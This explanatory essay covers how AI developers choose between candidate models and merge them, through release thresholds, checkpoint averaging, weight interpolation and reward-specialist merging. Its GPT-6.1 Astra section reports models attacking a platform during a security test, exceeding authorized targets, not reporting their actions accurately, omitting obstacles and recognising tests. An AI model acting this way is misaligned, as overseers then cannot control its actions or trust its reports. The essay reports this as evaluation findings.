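When developers are willing to block a launch over a model's behaviour, they treat behaviour as a threshold rather than a score. If they maximize a combination of scores, a large gain on one can make up for a loss on another. If they set a threshold, they don't release a model that misses it, however good it is otherwise, and passing by a wide margin earns no extra credit. Developers can end up choosing different models from the same candidates under the two rules, as these invented figures show.

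| Candidate | Capability score | Tasks on which it stays within its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 94% |
| B | 86 | 96% |
| C | 80 | 99% |

If the developers add the two columns, they choose A. If they choose the most capable model that stays within its instructions on at least 95% of tasks, they choose B, and if they raise the threshold to 98%, they choose C. When capability and obedience conflict, as they do here, the most capable model that passes will tend to pass only narrowly. If the measurements are noisy, its true rate may be below the threshold.

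NVIDIA used both rules for its compressed models. A candidate had to keep a median of at least 99% of the original's benchmark scores, and its answers could be at most 5% longer. Within those limits, NVIDIA aimed for the highest speed and the smallest memory use. The released version of the larger model kept 99.62%, and its answers were 0.44% longer.

A model can pass a threshold on the median while getting much worse on some benchmarks, because nearly half of them can fall by any amount without changing the median. The early candidate that kept 99.18% would have passed, even though its score on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual knowledge test, fell 5%, from 74.49 to 70.81, and its score on a test of banking tasks fell 9%, from 21.65 to 19.72. Some of these losses may be noise.

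### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI applied a threshold to behaviour in September 2026. Earlier that month it had released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model. Its evidence included a new evaluation that it built after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

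A score like this is weaker evidence if developers had the evaluation in mind during training. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a less favourable result on a related question. It found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

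OpenAI had planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to the user.

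Mint reports that the model was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorized behaviour. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in persistence could have justified the release. OpenAI instead planned to keep the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

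OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only recently, after cutting off the models' internet access. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak and, in response, adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses.

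Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, and GPT-6.2 was worse than GPT-6 on at least one measure of it. The bar for release therefore does not require a new model to match the old one on every measure. GPT-6.2 may still have done better than GPT-6.1, but the news reports give no figures for the bar or for GPT-6.1, which was shelved.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline, because the evaluations have become more misleading. This conclusion follows if the model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. In that case, choosing models by test results would partly select for the ability to recognize tests.

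### Different balances in released models

Thresholds do not determine how to rank the models that pass, unless one does at least as well as the others on every measure and better on some. OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, saying it is better both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Many released models, however, make different trade-offs.

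AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, shows a large difference of this sort. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The non-hallucination rate is the share of the questions it does not answer correctly on which it declines or gives a partial answer instead of a wrong one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists both figures for NVIDIA's model and for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two middle columns below are calculated from these figures.

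| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Declined or partial | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.95% | 52.8% | 2.3% | 4.09% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 26.20% | 22.2% | 51.6% | 69.96% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash answers more questions correctly than NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, but it almost always guesses when it lacks the answer. Nemotron declines to answer, or answers only in part, on about half of all questions. Neither model has both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so the ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the two models tie at c ≈ 0.61, and Nemotron ranks higher at any larger penalty.

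## Does averaging weights bring a model closer to the optimum of its objective?

Developers can also create a new model by weight averaging, which takes a weighted mean of each parameter across several models. This uses no reward or training data, so the effect depends on which models are averaged. Averaging late checkpoints from one run usually brings a model closer to the optimum of its training objective. Averaging a trained model with its initial model usually moves it away from that optimum, and developers do this when they want something the training objective left out.

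### Why averaged networks work at all

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its output is ab, and its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their mean, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. Similarly, swapping two neurons in a layer of a large network, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Two training runs from different random starts can therefore learn the same features in different neurons, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated features.

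Now suppose two models both start at (1, 1), and further training takes one to (2, 0.5) and the other to (0.8, 1.25). Both have zero loss. Their mean is (1.4, 0.875), which outputs 1.225 and has a loss of only 0.05. Researchers use the term linear mode connectivity when the loss along the straight line between two trained models stays about as low as at the ends. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) describe it in *WARP* as an empirical observation about models fine-tuned from a shared pre-trained model. It usually holds for such models but isn't guaranteed for a particular pair.

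### Two uses of the same arithmetic

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its loss is (θ − 10)². Two checkpoints from late in training, at θ = 9 and θ = 12, have losses of 1 and 4. Their mean, θ = 10.5, has a loss of 0.25, which is lower than either. For this loss, the loss of the mean equals the mean of the losses minus the variance of the checkpoints, or 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25.

Averaging therefore removes the spread between checkpoints but not the error they share. Checkpoints at 11 and 14 have the same spread as those at 9 and 12, but both are above the optimum. Their mean, 12.5, has a loss of 6.25, which is below their average loss of 8.5 but well above the better checkpoint's loss of 1.

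For the other use, suppose training started at 0 and reached 10, but the developers would prefer 8 because the training objective leaves out something they care about. They can average the initial and final weights, which places the model somewhere on the line between them.

| Share of the way from start to end | θ | Trained loss, (θ − 10)² | Intended loss, (θ − 8)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 64 |
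| 50% | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 80% | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 120% | 12 | 4 | 16 |

Going 80% of the way makes the model worse on the trained objective and better on the intended one. Developers have to find the right share by running evaluations, because the trained loss is always lowest at 100%. In a network with billions of weights, the intended optimum will almost never lie exactly on the line, so developers can only find the best point along it.

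### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Each training step uses a small sample of the data, so the steps are noisy. When the learning rate, which sets the step size, is high, the weights keep jumping around the best values. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss along straight lines between neighbouring checkpoints of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. The checkpoints were 500 steps apart, and the loss was significantly lower at the midpoint than at either end.

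Zhou and colleagues picture the loss as a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Single checkpoints sit on the sides, while their average lies near the floor. When they averaged eight checkpoints at a time, the loss fell steadily along the path from one average to the next. They also prove, for a simplified valley with random noise, that the expected squared distance from the floor falls roughly as 1/n for an average of n checkpoints, provided the checkpoints are far enough apart.

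Averaging also undoes some recent progress, because it includes older weights. If the model moves along the valley floor at a steady speed, the plain mean of eight checkpoints 500 steps apart sits where the model was 1,750 steps before the latest checkpoint. A longer window removes more noise but increases this lag.

Developers can reduce this lag by giving recent weights more influence. An exponential moving average does this by updating a running mean after every step:

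θ_avg ← (1 − μ)·θ_avg + μ·θ.

In an exponential average with μ = 0.01, the latest 69 steps carry half of the total weight. Putting more weight on recent checkpoints isn't always better, though. On GPT-2 Small, Zhou and colleagues got a lower loss from a plain mean of eight checkpoints than from either of the two exponential averages they tried.

Lowering the learning rate removes much of the same noise, since smaller steps make smaller jumps. In fact, averaging can imitate a falling learning rate. The mean of three successive checkpoints θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ can be written as

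θ₁ + ⅔(θ₂ − θ₁) + ⅓(θ₃ − θ₂).

The equal average of three successive checkpoints is the first checkpoint plus two thirds of the next update and one third of the one after it. Weighting the checkpoints differently approximates other learning-rate schedules. The match is inexact because training with smaller steps would have led to different parameters, and the gradients would have been computed there instead.

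NVIDIA used this method while pre-training the model described in *Nemotron 3 Super*. After a short warm-up, it held the learning rate constant until 20 trillion tokens, then lowered it over the last 5 trillion. It saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and computed three averages, using the checkpoints from the latest 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best average scored 2–4 points above the latest checkpoint on the mean of 12 benchmarks. NVIDIA chose the best average on those same benchmarks, which slightly inflates the measured gain.

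The gap narrowed as the learning rate fell, and by the end the averages and the ordinary checkpoints scored about the same. On a smaller 30-billion-parameter model, averages that imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens beat a real decay, but averages that imitated 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens did not. NVIDIA still chose a 500-billion-token average of the large model as the starting point for post-training.

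Averaging also saved NVIDIA computation. Developers normally decay the learning rate in a separate run before evaluating an unfinished model, because scores at a high learning rate are noisy and too low. NVIDIA estimates that replacing these runs with weight averaging could save about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16% of the pre-training budget.

The Korean company SK Telecom also averaged checkpoints at the end of pre-training. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model that averages the last six checkpoints, with more weight on the recent ones. The checkpoints were 1.6 billion tokens apart, so the window covered only about 0.1% of pre-training. The report states that such an average was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window, but gives no scores with that claim.

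*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from the end of training a model called Soofi S. The team lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak, held it there for 1.58 trillion tokens, and then tried lowering it to zero over another 0.3 trillion. This last stage brought no clear improvement on benchmarks, so they kept the last checkpoint from before it. If averaging works by imitating a lower learning rate, it would probably have helped little at that point either.

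| Model and stage | Learning rate, as a share of its peak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super, constant phase | 100% | Best average 2–4 points ahead |
| A.X K2, end of pre-training | 10% | Average ahead of every single checkpoint |
| Nemotron 3 Super, end of decay | 1% | Average and checkpoint about equal |
| Soofi S, before the discarded stage | 1% | No clear gain from lowering the rate to zero |

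These models differ in size, data and batch size, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but the pattern fits the explanation. Benchmark scores also don't directly measure the pre-training objective, which is to predict the next token. Zhou and colleagues measured next-token loss on held-out text for GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 2 billion parameters, and found the same pattern. Averages had a lower loss than single checkpoints while the learning rate was high, and this advantage faded as the learning rate fell.

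### Averaging several runs

Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, which limits what averaging them can do. To make a model soup, developers instead fine-tune one pre-trained model several times with different settings and average the resulting weights. In a greedy soup, they add a model only if it improves the average's performance on a validation set.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, tested how reliably this works for pairs. They took 70 versions of CLIP (a model that matches images with text) that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. They merged all 2,415 possible pairs and tested each merged model on ImageNet and on five image sets that differ from it. On each measure, they compared the merged model with the better of the two models it was made from.

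A substantial fraction of the pairs did worse on both measures, six of them so badly that the researchers left them off the plot. Gains on both measures came from a subset of pairs whose changes from the pre-trained model pointed in similar directions. The researchers then built a soup by adding only models whose changes aligned well with those already in it. This soup performed about as well as a greedy soup that used a validation set.

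A merged model can perform worse than its better parent even when linear mode connectivity holds, as the checkpoints at 11 and 14 showed. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to make averaging worthwhile.

The merging rule in this test, called Model Stock, also mixes the two uses of averaging. In each layer, it takes the mean of the two models' changes and multiplies it by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine similarity between those changes. If the changes point the same way, c is 1 and the layer keeps their full mean. If c is 0.5, the layer keeps two thirds of the mean, and if c is 0, it returns to the pre-trained weights.

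Even a plain average of dissimilar fine-tuning runs can lie closer to the pre-trained model than any of the runs does. For example, the mean of two perpendicular weight changes of length 1 has length 0.71, and the mean of four has length 0.5. If the averaged model performs better, averaging may have removed noise, undone part of the fine-tuning, or both.

### Interpolation toward the initial model and the KL penalty

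Interpolation toward the initial model makes the second use explicit. For initial weights θ₀ and trained weights θ₁, the new weights are

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ₀ + λ·θ₁.

The averaged model is the initial model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Researchers introduced this method for image models in 2022 under the name WiSE-FT. Fine-tuning on one collection of images often made a model worse on other kinds of images, and averaging its weights with those of the initial model recovered some of the lost performance.

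For language models, the effect of λ has a close link to the KL penalty. As the first section explained, the optimum for reward r and penalty strength β is π⋆ ∝ π₀·exp(r/β). Suppose we mix the two policies geometrically, by raising each response's probabilities to the powers 1 − λ and λ, multiplying them, and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

π₀^(1−λ)·π⋆^λ ∝ π₀^(1−λ)·π₀^λ·exp(λr/β) = π₀·exp(r/(β/λ)).

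This is exactly the optimum for the same reward with a penalty strength of β/λ. Going halfway back to the initial model (λ = 0.5) therefore doubles the penalty strength. In the earlier example with two responses, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the better one a probability of 0.99995. Mixing that optimum with the initial model at λ = 0.1 lowers the probability to 0.731, which is the optimum for β = 1.

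Each such mixture has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence from π₀. Developers who had π⋆ for one value of β could therefore obtain the whole Pareto front between reward and KL divergence without training again. An interpolated policy would be worse than π⋆ on the training objective but optimal for one that penalizes KL divergence more heavily.

Averaging weights gives this mixture only approximately. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits were linear in the weights, averaging weights would average the logits, which is the same as mixing the token probabilities geometrically. But real logits are not linear in the weights. For example, if a logit is the product of two weights that both go from 1 to 3 in training, it rises from 1 to 9. The average of the two logits is 5, but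 the averaged weights, 2 and 2, give 4. If both weights go only from 1 to 1.1, the average logit is 1.105 and the averaged weights give 1.1025. The approximation is therefore better when training changes the weights less.

Another gap arises because the formula mixes the probabilities of complete responses, while a model picks one token at a time. Suppose the initial model is equally likely to start with X or Y, and equally likely to follow X with a good or a bad ending. Training then multiplies the odds of "X and a good ending" by 100 relative to every other response. Halfway back to the initial model, the exact mixture starts with X 84.6% of the time. Mixing only the first token's probabilities gives 87.7%, because this calculation leaves out how the probabilities of the endings change.

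These approximations can be good enough in practice. Hugging Face used both kinds of averaging for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters released in 2025. Training on people's preferences had weakened the model's handling of long texts. Hugging Face first averaged checkpoints from the preference training, then averaged the result with a checkpoint from an earlier stage, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This recovered the lost performance on RULER, a family of long-text tests, without the kind of extra training stage that NVIDIA had used to deal with a similar loss, as the previous section described.

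A single λ scales every part of the update equally, even though some parts may do more harm than others. MonoSoup, a method proposed by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, splits each layer's change into a few strong directions and many weak ones and scales the two groups separately. On CLIP models, it improved average accuracy on unfamiliar images by about 1% over the best competing method, and by up to 8% for some weak checkpoints. Deleting the weak directions made the models worse on both familiar and unfamiliar images, even when the strong ones held 95% of the total squared change.

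### Three averages in one procedure

WARP combines checkpoint averaging, a soup and interpolation toward the initial model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its developers at Google DeepMind include some of the researchers behind WARM, the earlier method for averaging reward models. Each round has three stages:

1. Several reinforcement learning runs start from the same weights. In each, the KL penalty measures distance from an exponential moving average of the run's own policy, with an update rate of 0.01, instead of from the fixed initial model.
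2. The developers merge the final policies from these runs.
3. They interpolate between the merged policy and the weights from which the round started. The result can serve as the starting point for another round.

In the first stage, the reference model follows the policy during training. The penalty keeps the policy close to the initial model at first and lets it move further later. This resembles DeepSeek's practice of replacing the reference model every 400 steps, except that the reference changes gradually. Such a run does not maximize any fixed KL-regularized objective from start to finish, because the reference depends on the path the policy has taken.

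The second stage uses spherical interpolation to avoid the shrinkage that a plain average causes. For two perpendicular changes of length 1, it multiplies each by 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the combined change still has length 1. Only the third stage moves the model back toward the start, by an amount the developers set with one number.

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on versions of Gemma, Google's open model, with about 7 billion parameters. They report that it reached a higher reward than ordinary training at the same KL divergence, and that the resulting models outperformed other open models. The finished model needs no extra compute to run, but the method requires several reinforcement learning runs in every round.

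For a given reward and initial model, the exact front between reward and KL divergence is the highest reward any policy can reach at each divergence. If WARP reaches a higher reward than ordinary runs at the same divergence, those runs were below the front and the averaged policy is closer to it. If a policy were already on the front, interpolation alone would only trade reward for a smaller divergence. However, the reward here comes from a reward model, so a policy can get closer to this front without giving people better answers.

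### Accuracy and calibration

Post-training often makes models overconfident. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model is always 90% confident but right only 40% of the time, the error is 0.5.

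*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares several pre-trained models with the versions their developers released after post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, the calibration error of Gemma 3 12B rose from 0.02 to 0.53 after post-training, and its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

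They then made a series of models between each pair, mostly by spherical interpolation, and tested them without further training. For the Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the best intermediate model was over 4 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the post-trained version, and also more accurate than the pre-trained version. The best λ for the larger models was around 0.4 to 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the best λ differed between GPQA and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

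| Test and λ | Accuracy, pre-trained | Accuracy, interpolated | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, interpolated | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, λ = 0.9 | 46.5% | 51.0% | 50.7% | 0.074 | 0.198 |
| GPQA, λ = 0.7 | 31.5% | 33.0% | 29.1% | 0.065 | 0.320 |

Calibration error drops by a large amount in both rows, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. The lead on BBH is only 0.3 points, and GPQA has a few hundred questions, so chance can shift its score by about two points. Choosing λ on the same test would also inflate the best score.

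A geometric mixture of two models can be more accurate than either of them. Suppose there are two questions, each with two possible answers. The pre-trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.4 on the second, and the post-trained model gives it 0.4 on the first and 0.9 on the second. If each model picks its more probable answer, each gets one question right. An equal geometric mixture gives the right answer a probability of 0.71 on both questions, so it gets both right. This happens because, on each question, the model that is wrong is less confident than the one that is right.

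Moving toward the pre-trained model made the interpolated models worse at following instructions, as measured by IFEval, and increased toxicity, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed stable. Hu and colleagues say that some intermediate models dominate the post-trained version, which is true for accuracy and calibration on a given test. Once instruction following and toxicity count as objectives too, choosing λ becomes a trade-off. Developers who choose the λ that does best on knowledge tests may undo some of the behaviour that post-training was meant to produce.

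### Going beyond the trained model

The interpolation formula also allows λ to be greater than 1. Setting λ to 1.5, for example, extends the change that training made by half. ExPO, a method published in 2024, extends the change between a supervised fine-tuned model and the same model after preference training. Its developers reported higher scores on preference benchmarks for a range of open models.

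When extrapolation lowers a loss, training had stopped short of the minimum along that line. For example, if training on the loss (θ − 10)² starts at θ = 0 and stops at 6, extrapolating to λ = 1.5 moves θ to 9 and reduces the loss from 16 to 1. Extrapolating to λ = 2 moves θ past the minimum to 12, where the loss is 4. If training had already reached 10, any extrapolation would increase the loss.

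To conclude that a language model's training stopped short of its KL-regularized optimum, we would need to see the full objective rise, not just the reward, because the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from maximizing reward. Extrapolating the exact optimum π⋆ to λ = 2 gives the optimum for half the penalty strength, by the same formula as before. In the example with two responses and β = 1, this raises the probability of the better response from 0.731 to 0.881. Average reward rises by the same amount, but the full objective, including the penalty, falls from 0.620 to 0.553.

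Zhou and colleagues applied extrapolation to pre-training, which has no KL penalty to complicate the comparison. Their method, Extra-Merge, first averages checkpoints to remove noise. It then finds the main direction in which recent averages have moved and takes small steps further along it, keeping the point with the lowest validation loss. In their GPT-2 and LLaMA runs, this consistently gave a lower loss than either the latest checkpoint or the plain average. Part of the step may only make up for the lag that averaging introduces, but the lower loss than the latest checkpoint suggests that it does more than that.

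They also tried the method on Pythia-12B, an open model. The mean score on four benchmarks was 56.88 for the latest checkpoint, 57.07 for a plain average of checkpoints and 57.47 after extrapolation. These gains are small, and the search used the average benchmark score to decide how far to extrapolate, so some of the last gain probably comes from tuning on the same benchmarks used to report the result.

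Extrapolation can also fail badly. Hu and colleagues scaled the change from a pre-trained model to its post-trained version by λ, and performance dropped catastrophically when λ was above 1. That change covers all of post-training, whereas ExPO extends only the change from preference training, and Extra-Merge takes small steps and stops when the loss no longer improves. Extrapolating in a straight line is reasonably reliable near models that training has already reached, but less so further away.

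## What does merging models trained on different rewards optimize?

Most of the averages in the previous section combined models trained on the same objective. Developers can also merge specialists, which are models each trained for one domain or behaviour. If each specialist is exactly optimal for its own reward, combining their probabilities in a particular way gives the optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards. Averaging their weights takes less compute but has no such guarantee, and the result can be worse on every reward than another model with the same architecture.

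### The exact result

Suppose developers train several specialists from the same initial model π₀ with the same penalty strength β, and each one reaches the optimum for its reward:

πᵢ(y) = π₀(y)·exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ.

Now mix these policies geometrically, as in the previous section, with weights wᵢ that sum to one:

π₁^w₁·π₂^w₂·…·πₙ^wₙ ∝ π₀·exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ)/β).

The exponents on π₀ sum to one, and normalizing the probabilities removes the constants Zᵢ. The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards at the same β. Developers who had the exact specialists could therefore get the optimal policy for any weights without further training.

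In the next example, π₀ gives responses A, B and C equal probability, and β is 0.1. A is the best response for the first reward, B is the best for the second, and C is fairly good for both.

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 88.1% | 0.004% | 44.0% | 4.5% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.004% | 88.1% | 44.0% | 4.5% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 90.9% |

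Each specialist produces C only 12% of the time, and so does the ordinary mean, which is equivalent to picking a specialist at random for each prompt. The geometric mean produces C 91% of the time. A response is likely under the geometric mean only if it has a reasonable probability under both specialists, and A and B each have almost none under one of them.

The result depends on the KL penalty, because the penalty makes a specialist's probabilities reflect how it ranks its second-best and third-best responses. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give an example with four responses. The first is best for one reward and the second is best for the other. One of the remaining two scores 0.5 on both rewards, and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, each specialist always gives its single best response, so the specialists'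 outputs are the same whichever of the last two is the good compromise. No method that uses only the specialists can then tell which one it is. Some developers set the penalty's weight, β, to zero, and so lose the guarantee.

The specialists must also share the same penalty strength β for the weights wᵢ to reflect how heavily each reward counts. If β differs, the exponent becomes the sum of wᵢrᵢ/βᵢ. For example, if one specialist had β = 0.1 and another had β = 0.2, an equal geometric mean would count the first reward twice as heavily as the second.

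### Applying it one token at a time

Nobody can compute the geometric mean over whole responses for a real model, because rescaling it would require the probability of every possible response. Shi and colleagues propose an approximation called multi-objective decoding. At each step, every specialist computes logits for the next token from the text so far. The method takes the weighted mean of these logits and picks the token with the highest value.

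This can go wrong when the specialists agree on the next token for different reasons. Suppose a response is either X followed by P or Q, or just Y.

| Response | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then P | 58% | 2% | 17.5% |
| X, then Q | 2% | 58% | 17.5% |
| Y | 40% | 40% | 65.0% |

Y is clearly the best compromise when whole responses are compared. But both specialists start with X 60% of the time, so the token-by-token rule picks X. That leaves only P and Q, each of which one of the specialists would give only 2% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may lower performance.

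Real specialists also fall short of their optima. Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest error in a specialist's log-probability for any response. The proportionality factor grows exponentially with how far the policies are from π₀. The bound guarantees a small loss only when the errors are small, and per-token errors can add up over a response. An error of 0.01 per token in the same direction adds up to 5 over 500 tokens.

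The method still worked fairly well in Shi and colleagues' experiments. They trained three specialists from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With the three rewards weighted equally, multi-objective decoding achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than averaging the specialists' parameters. It did worse than training directly on the weighted sum when the only rewards were harmlessness and humour. These comparisons measure only reward, whereas the theorem is about reward minus the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues could not measure the KL divergence directly because their method picks one token at a time without defining a distribution to sample from.

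They also combined three models of different sizes, which weight averaging cannot do. One was a 7-billion-parameter model trained for coding, and the others were 13-billion-parameter models trained for safety and general quality. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 55.7% on the reasoning test BBH, higher than any of the three models alone, but 22.0% on a coding test, lower than any of them. Increasing the coding model's weight to 0.75 raised the coding score to 45.1%, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. The coding model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the exact result does not strictly apply to it.

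The main drawback compared with weight averaging is cost, since all the specialists have to run for every token.

### Why averaging weights can miss the best compromise

Averaging weights gives the same result as averaging logits if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer. In general it does not, and Shi and colleagues prove that there are cases where no average of the specialists' weights gives the optimal policy for the weighted sum. The problem can arise even without the complications of a neural network. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and there are two rewards:

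R₁ = −(x² + 9y²)

R₂ = −(9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

The first specialist ends up at (0, 0), where R₁ is highest, and the second at (1, 1), where R₂ is highest.

| Model | x | y | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Specialist 2 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Best for R₁ + R₂ | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The model at (0.9, 0.1) dominates the average of the two specialists. R₂ depends much more on x than R₁ does, so a good compromise puts x close to the second specialist's value. R₁ depends much more on y, so y should stay close to the first specialist's value. Averaging can't do both, because it mixes the two specialists in the same proportions for both parameters. Changing those proportions doesn't help, because every point strictly between the specialists is dominated by some other model.

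Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, derive the best proportion for each parameter when the rewards are quadratic and each parameter contributes separately. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the curvatures of R₁ and R₂ for parameter j, meaning how steeply each reward falls as that parameter moves away from its best value. If the developers put weight μ on R₂ and 1 − μ on R₁, the second specialist's share of parameter j should be

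λⱼ = μbⱼ / ((1 − μ)aⱼ + μbⱼ).

With equal weights, this gives 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y, as in the table. A single share is right for every parameter if bⱼ/aⱼ is the same for all of them. So the average stays on the Pareto front if one reward's curvature is a constant multiple of the other's.

Even then, the averaging weights may need to differ from the reward weights. If R₂ is four times as curved as R₁ in every parameter, the optimum for equal reward weights puts 80% of the averaging weight on the second specialist. The plain average is also on the front, but it is the optimum for reward weights of 0.8 on R₁ and 0.2 on R₂.

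Rame and colleagues also bound the loss in reward from weight averaging in this quadratic setting. Suppose that each specialist scores Δ higher on its own reward than the other specialist does, and that the developers weight the two rewards equally. If the curvatures differ by a factor of at most 2 for every parameter, the best average falls short of the optimum by at most 2.8% of Δ. For a factor of 9 the limit is 16%, and it approaches 25% as the factor grows. In the example above, Δ is 10 and the shortfall is 1.6, the largest possible for a factor of 9.

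The rewards of a real network are not quadratic in its weights, but this is a reasonable approximation when the specialists are close together.

### The Rewarded Soups experiments

Rame and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of models trained on different rewards as a way to offer many trade-offs with less training. Training on a weighted sum of rewards requires a separate run for every set of coefficients, whereas averaging requires one run per reward, after which developers can try as many mixtures as they like.

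For their language experiments, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to follow instructions. From that model, they ran reinforcement learning separately for each of two reward models. On news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the article. They averaged the weights of the two trained models in different proportions, measured both rewards, and compared the results with those of models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards.

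The two methods produced similar fronts. To compare them, Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for weighted sums. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for weighted sums. In an image-captioning experiment, it was 0.140 for both.

Averaging did better when the rewards were similar. With two reward models for the beauty of generated images, the averaged models beat those trained on weighted sums. A mixture with 10% or 20% of the second specialist beat the first specialist on its own reward. Averaging did worse than weighted sums on a pair of captioning metrics that conflicted more strongly, and its results also got worse when the researchers added an image reward that was inversely related to image quality. This fits the bound, since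 conflicting rewards are likely to differ more in curvature.

These experiments show that averaging can match training on a weighted sum, but a model trained that way may itself be well below the true Pareto front. Rame and colleagues state that the true front is unknown and that they define it relative to a training procedure. They suspect that averaging sometimes does better because it also removes noise, as it does when developers average checkpoints from one run.

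They also checked for linear mode connectivity, which for rewards means that an averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the same average of the specialists' scores. Their averaged models generally met this condition, but meeting it does not imply Pareto optimality. In the two-parameter example, the averaged model meets it by scoring −2.5 on each reward, compared with the specialists' mean of −5, but is still dominated.

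### Task arithmetic and TIES

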